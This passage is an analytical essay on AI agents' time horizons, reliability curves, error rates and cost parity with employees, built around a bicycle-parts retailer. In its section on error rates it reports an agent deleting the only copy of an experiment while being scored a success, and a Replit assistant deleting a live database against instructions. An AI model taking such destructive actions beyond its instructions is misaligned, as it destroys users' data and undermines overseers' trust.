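Nearly all of these results concern verifiable tasks, whose output a person or a program can check quickly and clearly. The usual example is code that has to pass a set of tests. The November update also covered work that requires judgment, and the models did much worse on it.

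In one exercise, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on a year ago, when it rated models clearly below it. The bar is presumably low, since the researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

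One cause is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as with the decision to drop a brand of tyres at the bicycle-parts retailer. The sales figures take a season to come in, and even then the owner can't see what would have happened if the brand had stayed.

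The same features make progress hard to track. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend on software tasks to get a date, but for judgment they so far have only two ratings, taken a year apart, which don't establish a rate of progress.

### A month, a year and the doubling time

The illustrative projection below assumes that the best models had a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and that the doubling time stays constant after that.

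Going from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours, about 4.2 times as long, takes 2.1 doublings (log₂ 4.2). At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about seven months, so the trend would reach a working month in July 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as 40 hours and takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months, so the trend would reach it at the end of July 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend and got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for the 167-hour month, which starts a year later than July 2027.

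The choice of doubling time makes a large difference.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to 2025 | 14 | 38 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, as of January 2026 | 9 | 24 |
| 3.6 months (about 110 days) | As of November 2026 | 7 | 20 |
| 89 days | Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 6 | 17 |

Errors in the starting point matter less. If 40 hours is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates move by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a larger effect. If the 80% time horizon is still about five times shorter, it is now eight hours, and both dates come more than eight months later.

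### Why a one-year time horizon would not automate a firm

METR gives three reasons why a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. These reasons apply equally to a time horizon of a year.

The people METR times are new to each task, so the time horizon describes work that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors and agents on some of METR's own software repairs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times, and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratios held for longer work, 40 hours of a contractor's time would be only about two to eight hours of an experienced employee's. A retailer's chief buyer knows which factory ships late and which one exaggerates its stock, and can settle in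 a morning an order that would take a stranger a week. Agents can pick up some of this knowledge by reading years of old emails, which no new employee would do, but only where somebody wrote it down.

METR's second reason is that its tasks come from a few fields, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, task length may not be the right measure. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, sorted its tasks by how long a skilled user would need. Agents took more steps on longer tasks: they averaged 150 or fewer on 21% of tasks under half an hour and on none over two hours. Their success was less closely tied to human time, because reading the screen and reacting to it caused separate difficulties. Much of the retailer's office work involves this kind of screen use, with a supplier's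 ordering page in one window and a spreadsheet in another.

The third reason is that METR's tasks are tidy. They have clear instructions and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that the gap between the two isn't growing.

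Newer evidence from inside AI companies is less encouraging for agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated time horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model in September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure is therefore about 12 minutes.

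Naam converted scores from an index of many other tests instead of using METR's measurements directly. The resulting 26.7 hours looks high, since a 50% time horizon of 40 hours suggests about eight hours at 80%. Even eight hours is 40 times 12 minutes, however. Critics also say some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make agents look worse than they are.

A constant gap of 40 times would only delay the dates by 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If so, the dates for real work would keep receding. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but it comes from actual work, whereas the finding of equal progress on messy and tidy tasks comes from tests and dates from early 2025.

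### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so it treats every doubling of a task's length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with length. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and follows a nearly straight line elsewhere. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

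Nguyen and Fithian's version better predicted agents' success on tasks that were not used to fit it. It mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models, whose time horizons were 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly changes those for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also accept that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their objection matters more for projecting that growth forward, because the data stop at about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that.

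Suppose that agents' underlying ability keeps growing at a steady rate and that their time horizon reaches one work month (167 hours) in July 2027. If doublings of the horizon beyond a month are as hard as the earlier ones, agents reach one work year 13 months later. If those doublings are twice as hard, it takes 26 months. If a year's work is hardly more difficult than a month's, agents reach the one-year horizon almost immediately. At the same rate of progress, the one-year horizon could therefore arrive anywhere between mid-2027 and the second half of 2029.

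The flat case is quite possible, because long projects tend to consist of shorter ones.

### Whether a firm has a task length

The retailer's 20 employees together work about 40,000 hours a year. If running the shop for a year counts as a single 40,000-hour task, the projection would have agents reaching that length in late 2029. If it counts as one person's working year, the date would be July 2028. If it counts as tens of thousands of small jobs, nearly all shorter than a day, agents may already have the time horizon they need.

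METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one without communicating. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

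By this rule, most of the retailer's work consists of short tasks. Two customers with cracked brake levers are unrelated cases, and most invoices are unrelated too. Buying is a longer task because earlier orders affect later decisions. If the buyer orders too many winter tyres in August, the shop has to cut their price in December, which uses up the money for spring stock and weakens its position when the supplier proposes new terms in February. Whoever negotiates those terms needs to know about the August order.

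An agent working on one part of a long project may need only a page of notes about the rest. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to split as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. They can split a month-long software project if someone first writes down how the pieces fit together, and they nearly always have to split a project that takes several years. She suspects that most large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it.

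On that view, the retailer needs agents with a time horizon of two weeks, or 80 working hours. The best models' horizon at 50% success would have to double once to reach that. But "consistently" means succeeding more than 50% of the time. At 80% success, the horizon is eight hours, and reaching 80 would take about a year at the current pace.

Cotra thinks splitting a long project into separate assignments probably won't fully work, because people benefit from a sense of the whole project that a list of assignments can't capture. Splitting a six-month project clearly enough for people without that sense to carry it out might itself be a two-month task. A firm's task length would then be the length of its longest indivisible task or the time needed to do the splitting, whichever is longer. If splitting a year's work took a third of a year, the same proportion as in her example, the retailer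 would need a time horizon of about 670 hours, which the projection reaches in early 2028.

An established shop has an advantage because people have already split most of the work into tasks. Agents could take over its job descriptions, monthly close of the accounts and fixed reordering dates as they stand. The remaining work is mainly the managing director's job of noticing when the arrangement no longer fits, for instance because a marketplace has changed its fees and half the catalogue now loses money. That could take an afternoon or most of a year. It also requires judgment, which METR's main measure hardly covers.

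Cotra also reports a colleague's proposal to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would need. The two are about equal for short tasks, but a team can finish long ones much sooner. If a project that would take one programmer a year takes a team six weeks, agents might manage it much sooner than the one-year figure suggests. A larger team can't shorten a shop's trading year in this way, because Christmas orders come at Christmas regardless of staffing. A large part of running a business for a year therefore consists of waiting and remembering, which METR's measurements leave out because they time people working as fast as they can.

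A direct test of a one-year time horizon is unlikely, because timing three people on a single 2,000-hour task would take 6,000 hours, more than twice the total for all human attempts in the 2025 paper. Anyone who makes a one-year time horizon the threshold for handover will have to rely on estimated task lengths and an extrapolated trend. If a firm's work splits into short pieces, most of them are already short enough for agents, and the owner has more reason to ask how often agents get them wrong.

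## Error rates on long, multi-step work

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will still fail at most long jobs if one mistake is enough to spoil them. When a job has n steps and the agent makes an error in a fraction e of them, its chance of finishing without any error is

(1 − e)^n

If errors are independent, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% moves that point to about 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step lets an agent finish much longer tasks.

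At the bicycle-parts retailer, an agent might reorder brake pads by reading the sales records, deciding how many to buy, finding the part number and filling in the supplier's form. If it copies the wrong part number, the rest of its work is wasted. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally risky and that the agent never repairs a mistake. In real work, the agent can often correct its errors. For example, if the supplier's website rejected unknown part numbers, the agent could try again.

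### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's results, counting minutes of human working time instead of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. Ord assumed that it stays constant. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% time horizon. If h is that horizon, the chance of success at a task of length t is

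S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting S(t) equal to a success rate p and taking logarithms gives the time horizon at that rate:

t_p = h × ln p / ln 0.5

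At 80% success this is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or about a third. At 99% it is 0.0145, or about a seventieth.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time for task horizons at 50% and 80% success, because halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

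The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the ratios in METR's 2025 paper ranged from four to six, so agents were failing at short tasks more often than the model predicts.

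Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a gap of about ten times. In a March research note, METR (2026) traced part of this gap to occasional failures at very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to over two hours and its 50% horizon fell to nine.

### A Weibull curve and the reliability lag

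In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a second number, w, to the half-life model:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^w)

The hazard rate is constant if w is 1, falls as a task goes on if w is below 1, and rises if w is above 1. Hamilton got values below 1 for every AI model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The values were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for the people METR had timed. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

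The horizon at success rate p is now

t_p = h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/w)

If the Weibull shape parameter w is 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches METR's 2025 range. But the 99% horizon is then 1/423 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 if the failure rate is constant (w = 1).

These ratios imply a reliability lag, the time between agents reaching a given task length at 50% success and reaching it at a higher rate. Under a constant hazard, the ratio of 69 is 6.1 doublings (log₂ 69), so at 3.6 months per doubling, 99% success trails 50% success by about 22 months. Under the Weibull curve, the ratio of 423 is 8.7 doublings, a lag of about 31 months. The illustration below again assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, and that all horizons keep doubling at the same pace.

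| Success rate | Horizon, constant hazard | Lag | Horizon, w = 0.7 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | none | 40 hours | none |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 months | 8 hours | 8 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 10 months | 2.7 hours | 14 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 22 months | 6 minutes | 31 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 34 months | 13 seconds | 49 months |

On these assumptions, agents would do a week's work with 99% success in September 2028 or the summer of 2029. Ord himself estimated a lag of about four years at 99%, because the doubling time in 2025 was seven months.

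The bottom rows of the table are very uncertain. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Thomas Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than METR's whole suite then contained. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, since no agent can score 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

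Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and puts the best models' 80% horizon at roughly six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. The analyses differ partly in how they treat tasks that no person has been timed doing.

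### What repeated attempts reveal

A hazard rate can appear to fall even if agents never become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose the agent's half-life is one hour on half of the retailer's jobs and ten hours on the rest. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour jobs, so it loses 28% of its successes over the first hour of job length. Between seven hours and eight, it loses only 7% of its remaining successes, because nearly all of them are on the easier kind of job. Anyone who fitted one curve to all the jobs would find a falling hazard rate, although the rate is constant for each kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

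Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that a horizon curve alone can't determine how the hazard changes within a task. In Zhao's model, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty to any degree, so a METR curve with steepness β is compatible with every value of w from β upwards. If β is 0.8, for example, the same curve could result from a hazard that falls (w = 0.8), stays constant (w = 1) or rises (w = 2) within each task. Testing more tasks once each would not distinguish these cases.

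The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that in a test of customer service, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts but had a pass^8 of only 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done poorly on others.

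Zhao uses the same kind of information to estimate w. Suppose β is 0.8 and an agent succeeds in half its attempts at tasks of a given length. Two attempts at the same task should both succeed 33% of the time if w is 0.8, 36% if w is 1, and 43% if w is 2. This percentage rises with w because a steeply rising hazard can produce METR's gently sloping curve only if tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, and two attempts at the same task will then usually have the same result.

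In METR's public data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. The evidence pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the first data set. The result was weaker in the newer data set, where three of the five strong models with enough attempts launched at different times showed a rising hazard, and none of the strong models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

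The method assumes that attempts at a task are independent, that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that METR's curve has the right shape. Interpreting the result as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data can't verify any of these assumptions. An eight-hour debugging job may well be harder from its first minute than a one-hour job, in which case a rising w would reflect harder tasks instead of agents becoming less reliable as they work. Giving agents the same task at several lengths would separate the two explanations.

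*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival explanation, in which agents fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks are more likely to contain one very hard step that the agent can't do, not because risk accumulates across steps. This predicts a METR curve with a steepness of about 1, and the fitted values for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. If long jobs fail at their hardest step, a firm could keep a person for that step and hand the rest to agents, but if they can fail at any step, someone has to watch the whole job.

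### Tests of long work

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the length of artificial tasks across 10,664 runs of nine models, most of them small or old. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain and can find each link only by inspecting the one before. A 72-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 always succeeded with two or four links, and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. If the risk of failure were the same at each link, that rate would imply 76% success with 16 links, but the model succeeded 13% of the time.

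In Mittal's other tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of a long run and 44% in the last third. This is consistent with an error rate that rises during a run, although a (1 − e)^n curve, which assumes a constant error rate, still fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal's forecasts for real work are less convincing. They start from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, which implies 2% success after eight steps, but the forecast is 42%.

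Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 more realistic tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs. In the simpler set-up, average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than (1 − e)^n predicts, but their comparison assumes that a long task has only about four times as many steps as a short one.

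Success rates fall much more slowly as tasks take humans longer than Ord's half-life implies. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 94% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest. With a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, it would have succeeded on only 22% of the longest tasks, even if the shortest all took the full five minutes and the longest took only two hours.

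The type of work mattered more than its length. Scores that give credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The retailer could therefore be ready to hand over its bookkeeping long before its website maintenance, even where both take people equally long.

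*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks that involve exchanging data with other software. Excluding chains that no model could finish, the models succeeded at 93% of single subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains. Multiplying the success rates for the separate subtasks would have predicted about 41% for the 20-subtask chains, 33 percentage points lower than the actual rate.

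The subtasks in a chain were only loosely connected, which probably explains some of the difference. The successful runs used a median of 14 actions for the 20 subtasks. Among the failures, 77% left the data in the correct final state but then made an error in reporting the answer. A shop could catch many of these errors by comparing the agent's report with the shop's records.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents finished the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Software agents often recovered without recognising their error, because failed tests and error messages steered them back. Agents operating computers noticed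 more of their errors but stayed stuck.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cautions that harder tasks may produce both the first error and the later ones, so the first need not cause the rest. But in its model of long runs, survival still depends mainly on how often agents detect and repair errors. For example, suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and any unrepaired error ruins the job. Repairing nine errors in ten cuts the rate of fatal errors to 0.1% per step and raises the agent's success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to 90%. A firm can help agents catch errors without waiting for a better model by giving them software that rejects impossible entries.

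### Ability has improved faster than consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service and general research tasks, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in general research.

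This is less damning than it sounds, because the measures deliberately exclude how often the agent succeeds. For example, consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that improved from 30% to 70% on every task would still score 0.16, despite making fewer than half as many errors.

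The separate measures are more useful to an employer. Most agents coped well when software failed or data arrived in a new format, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. This is a weakness for a retailer, because customers word the same complaint in different ways. Recent models are better at estimating their overall chance of success. On general research tasks, however, they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some of the newest are worse. The retailer can't yet rely on an agent's own confidence to decide which jobs need checking.

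### What error rate a firm needs

Kwa wrote in January that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially where reliability is critical and results are hard to check. But a LessWrong discussion started by Adams includes the argument that most AI research needs little reliability, since many experiments fail anyway and a few account for much of the benefit. A firm therefore has no single error rate at which it becomes ready for handover, because the acceptable rate depends on what happens after an error.

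Some errors are caught before they take effect. If the agent enters an invalid account number, for example, the bank rejects the payment and the agent tries again. Other errors take effect but can be undone. Suppose the retailer's agents answer 40,000 messages a year and handle 1% of them badly, and each mistake costs $20 to fix. The retailer would have 400 annoyed customers and spend $8,000 a year on fixes, which it could easily afford with sales of $10 million.

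The same 1% error rate would be too high if any single error would bankrupt the firm. Agents making ten such decisions a year, for example about whether a part is safe to sell, would have a 9.6% chance of bankrupting it each year (1 − 0.99^10). To keep that chance to 1%, they would need an error rate of 0.1% per decision. Rabanser and colleagues cite a much stricter US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

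Work that looks successful can also contain ruinous errors. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The test scored the run as a success. Rabanser and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Backups would make many such errors reversible, provided the agent can't delete them too.

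Copies of the same model may also share errors. If two bookkeepers each miss 5% of false invoices, and their mistakes are independent, 0.25% get past both. If the second is a copy of the first and repeats 80% of its misses, 4% get past both. METR's data suggest that errors do repeat across attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A fault in a model used by thousands of firms could also hit all of them in the same week, leaving them unable to turn to each other for supplies or credit.

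### When failure is predictable

The tendency of copies to repeat their results can also help a firm. Near its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each mixed task, its pass^8 would be about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same 50% horizon but a pass^8 of only 0.4%. A firm could hand over a third of its work to an agent like GPT-5 straight away, provided it knew which third, but could safely hand over almost nothing to the other agent.

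The retailer's own records might show that agents always get delivery questions right, often mishandle warranty claims and never negotiate a good price. It could then hand over the delivery questions years before agents reach a high success rate across all customer service. Firms can therefore hand over a good deal of work while the average score is still low, so the date at which agents reach 99% on mixed tasks is a poor guide to when firms begin.

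It takes many attempts to show that an agent almost never fails. Eight successes in eight attempts are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. A shop might get 300 delivery questions in a few days but never have had a supplier go bankrupt in the middle of a recall. A firm can therefore prove its agents fit for routine work while having almost no evidence about how they handle rare emergencies. This favours exception handling by people over full AI operation.

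### Human error and existing checks

Firms have always relied on staff who make mistakes. METR's March note mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. On METR's longer tasks, human testers succeeded about half the time when the task took around an hour and a half. Their success rate fell slowly after that, as Ord observed, and was still above 20% at 12 hours, compared with the 6% expected under a constant hazard rate. This may mean that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or only that METR's testers differed in skill.

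Requiring 99% reliability from agents may be unfair if people are the standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task at which an agent is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the trend would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. But the result depends heavily on how well people do at the longest tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion of the same measure, takes its title from one absurdly large estimate. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 shrinks to 35.9 minutes. Kwa also notes that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their results are a poor guide to the error rate of a motivated bookkeeper who has done the same job for ten years.

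Employers also protect themselves against their staff's errors. The retailer might require two signatures on large payments, compare its books with the bank's every month, count its stock and carry insurance. Many of these checks would work equally well on agents. If people still handle exceptions, one of them can investigate when the stock count is wrong. Under full AI operation, agents must also do the investigating, and they are not yet good at finding one another's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best scores were 27% on software runs and 32% on computer-use runs.

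A model trained specially to choose the best of several attempts did better than a much larger one, raising success on a test of computer use from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method works well for drafts, prices and computer code, because the firm can discard bad attempts before they do any harm. It can't help with an action that takes effect at once, such as telling an injured cyclist's lawyer that the firm accepts the blame.

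## When an AI agent costs less than an employee

An agent that fails half the time can still be cheaper than an employee if each attempt costs little and someone can tell which attempts failed. An agent reaches cost parity when an acceptable result from it, including the cost of checking and errors, costs no more than one from an employee.

### The cost of an acceptable result

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, but the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job. In September 2026 OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the two models cost about the same per task. The price per attempt can also understate the cost of a completed job, because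 the buyer pays for failed attempts too.

Let t be the length of a task in hours of human work, c the agent's running cost for each of those hours, K the cost of checking one attempt, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the check misses a fraction m of failures, and each missed failure does damage D. An attempt then costs ct + K + m(1 − p)D on average. Since only a fraction p of attempts succeed, an acceptable result costs

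(ct + K + m(1 − p)D) / p

The agent costs the same as an employee when this equals wt, where w is now the employee's full cost per hour rather than the shape of a Weibull curve. That cost includes wages, payroll taxes, holidays, equipment and the employee's own mistakes.

At the bicycle-parts retailer, an employee costs $60,000 a year for about 2,000 hours of work, or $30 an hour. Suppose an employee needs two hours, or $60, to write the catalogue pages for a new range of brakes. An agent does the job for $3 and succeeds 80% of the time. An employee spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, which costs $7.50, and misses one failure in ten, such as a page that matches a brake to the wrong bicycle. Each missed failure costs $100 in returned parts, which adds an average of $2 per attempt. The total is $12.50 per attempt, most of it for checking, and $12.50/0.8, or about $16, per acceptable result.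 The employee would be cheaper only if a missed failure cost more than $1,875, which it might if someone fitted the wrong brake and crashed.

### The longest task worth giving to an agent

In the simplest case, checking is free and catches every failure, and the hazard rate is constant. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, it needs 2^(t/T₅₀) attempts on average to succeed at a task of length t. It is cheaper than an employee when

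ct × 2^(t/T₅₀) < wt

Dividing both sides by ct and taking logarithms gives

t < T₅₀ × log₂(w/c)

An agent that costs a tenth as much as an employee breaks even on tasks it completes one time in ten. If its time horizon is 40 hours, those tasks are about 133 hours long. Cutting the agent's relative cost 13-fold would raise this break-even length to about 281 hours, while a tenfold longer time horizon would raise it to about 1,330. Each change is roughly a year's progress at recent rates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given test score falls 13-fold a year, and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year.

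The derivation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, although agents often fail repeatedly at the same task. But the limit is the same if the firm lets the agent try once and gives any failed task to an employee. The attempt costs ct and saves wt with probability p, so it is worth making whenever p is above c/w. A firm under full AI operation has no employee to fall back on, so it depends much more on retries succeeding.

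### Checking sets a floor

Now suppose an employee checks every attempt, and this takes a fraction v of the time the employee would need to do the work. The limit becomes

t < T₅₀ × log₂(1 / (c/w + v))

Even if the agent cost nothing to run, the limit would be T₅₀ × log₂(1/v), where T₅₀ is the time horizon and v is the share of working time spent on checks. With a time horizon of 40 hours and checks that take 20% of the working time, the limit is 93 hours. The table compares the limits with and without checking.

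| Agent | Longest task, free checking | Longest task, 20% checking |
|---|---|---|
| T₅₀ of 40 hours, a tenth of an employee's cost | 133 hours | 69 hours |
| Running cost falls 13-fold | 281 hours | 91 hours |
| Running cost falls to zero | No limit | 93 hours |
| T₅₀ rises tenfold | 1,330 hours | 695 hours |
| Cost falls 13-fold and T₅₀ rises tenfold | 2,809 hours | 907 hours |

Checking therefore sets a minimum cost for an acceptable result. The agent succeeds at a 40-hour task half the time, so an employee has to check two attempts on average. That costs 40% as much as having an employee do the task, however cheap the model is. Because of checking, the agent also needs a minimum time horizon before it can cost less than an employee on a given task. For a task that takes an employee a working year of 2,000 hours, checking alone would cost more than the employee until the agent's time horizon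 reached about 860 hours.

The floor applies only while the firm pays people to check the agents' work, which may not be worthwhile. A check is worthwhile only if it costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent. At the retailer, mistakes in the agents' 40,000 replies a year cost $8,000 to fix. Having an employee spend two minutes checking each reply would cost $40,000 a year, so the owner would do better to skip the checks and accept the mistakes.

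The owner might reason the same way about orders for brake parts, where the average loss so far could also be small. But if the worst mistake happens once in ten years, three years of records without one would make the checks look like a waste of money. Cheap agents make it more tempting to drop the checks, because human checking becomes most of the remaining cost. On verifiable tasks, a program can do the checking instead.

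### How sharp the limit is

One argument, made on an online forum in February 2026, is that reliability almost entirely sets a sharp limit on the tasks agents can profitably do. An employee's cost grows in proportion to the length of a task, while an agent's grows exponentially because it has to retry after failures. In the main example, the agent has a half-life of five hours, meaning it succeeds at half of tasks that long. It costs $17.60 an hour to run, against $150 for a person, and becomes more expensive than the person on tasks longer than about 16 hours. On this view, cheaper models can do little to raise that limit.

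The table supports much of this. With 20% checking, a year's fall in prices lengthens the limit by about 30%, while a year's growth in the time horizon makes the limit ten times longer. Under a constant hazard, each halving of c adds only one T₅₀ to the limit, even when checking is free.

But the claim holds only if the agent is already far cheaper than the employee. If the agent's cost, c, is two thirds of the employee's, w, and checking is free, the longest task worth giving to the agent is about 23 hours. A 13-fold fall in the agent's cost raises that limit to 171 hours. If c is higher than w, no task is worth giving to the agent, however long its time horizon. Price therefore matters most for newly released models, whose running costs may be close to a person's.

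The limit is also less sharp than the argument implies. If an agent has a 40-hour time horizon, its running cost is a tenth of an employee's and checking is free, it costs half as much as the employee on a 93-hour task, the same on a 133-hour task and twice as much on a 173-hour task. If the hazard (the rate at which the agent fails) falls during a task, as in the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7, the same cost ratios occur at 133, 222 and 324 hours.

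Firms can also divide the work. With 20% checking, an 80-hour task costs 20% more from this agent than from an employee, because the agent needs four attempts on average. If the firm splits the task into eight ten-hour pieces and checks each one, a failure wastes ten hours instead of 80, and the agent costs 36% as much as the employee. Splitting has its own cost, but it means the limit applies to the longest piece a firm can't divide.

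### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

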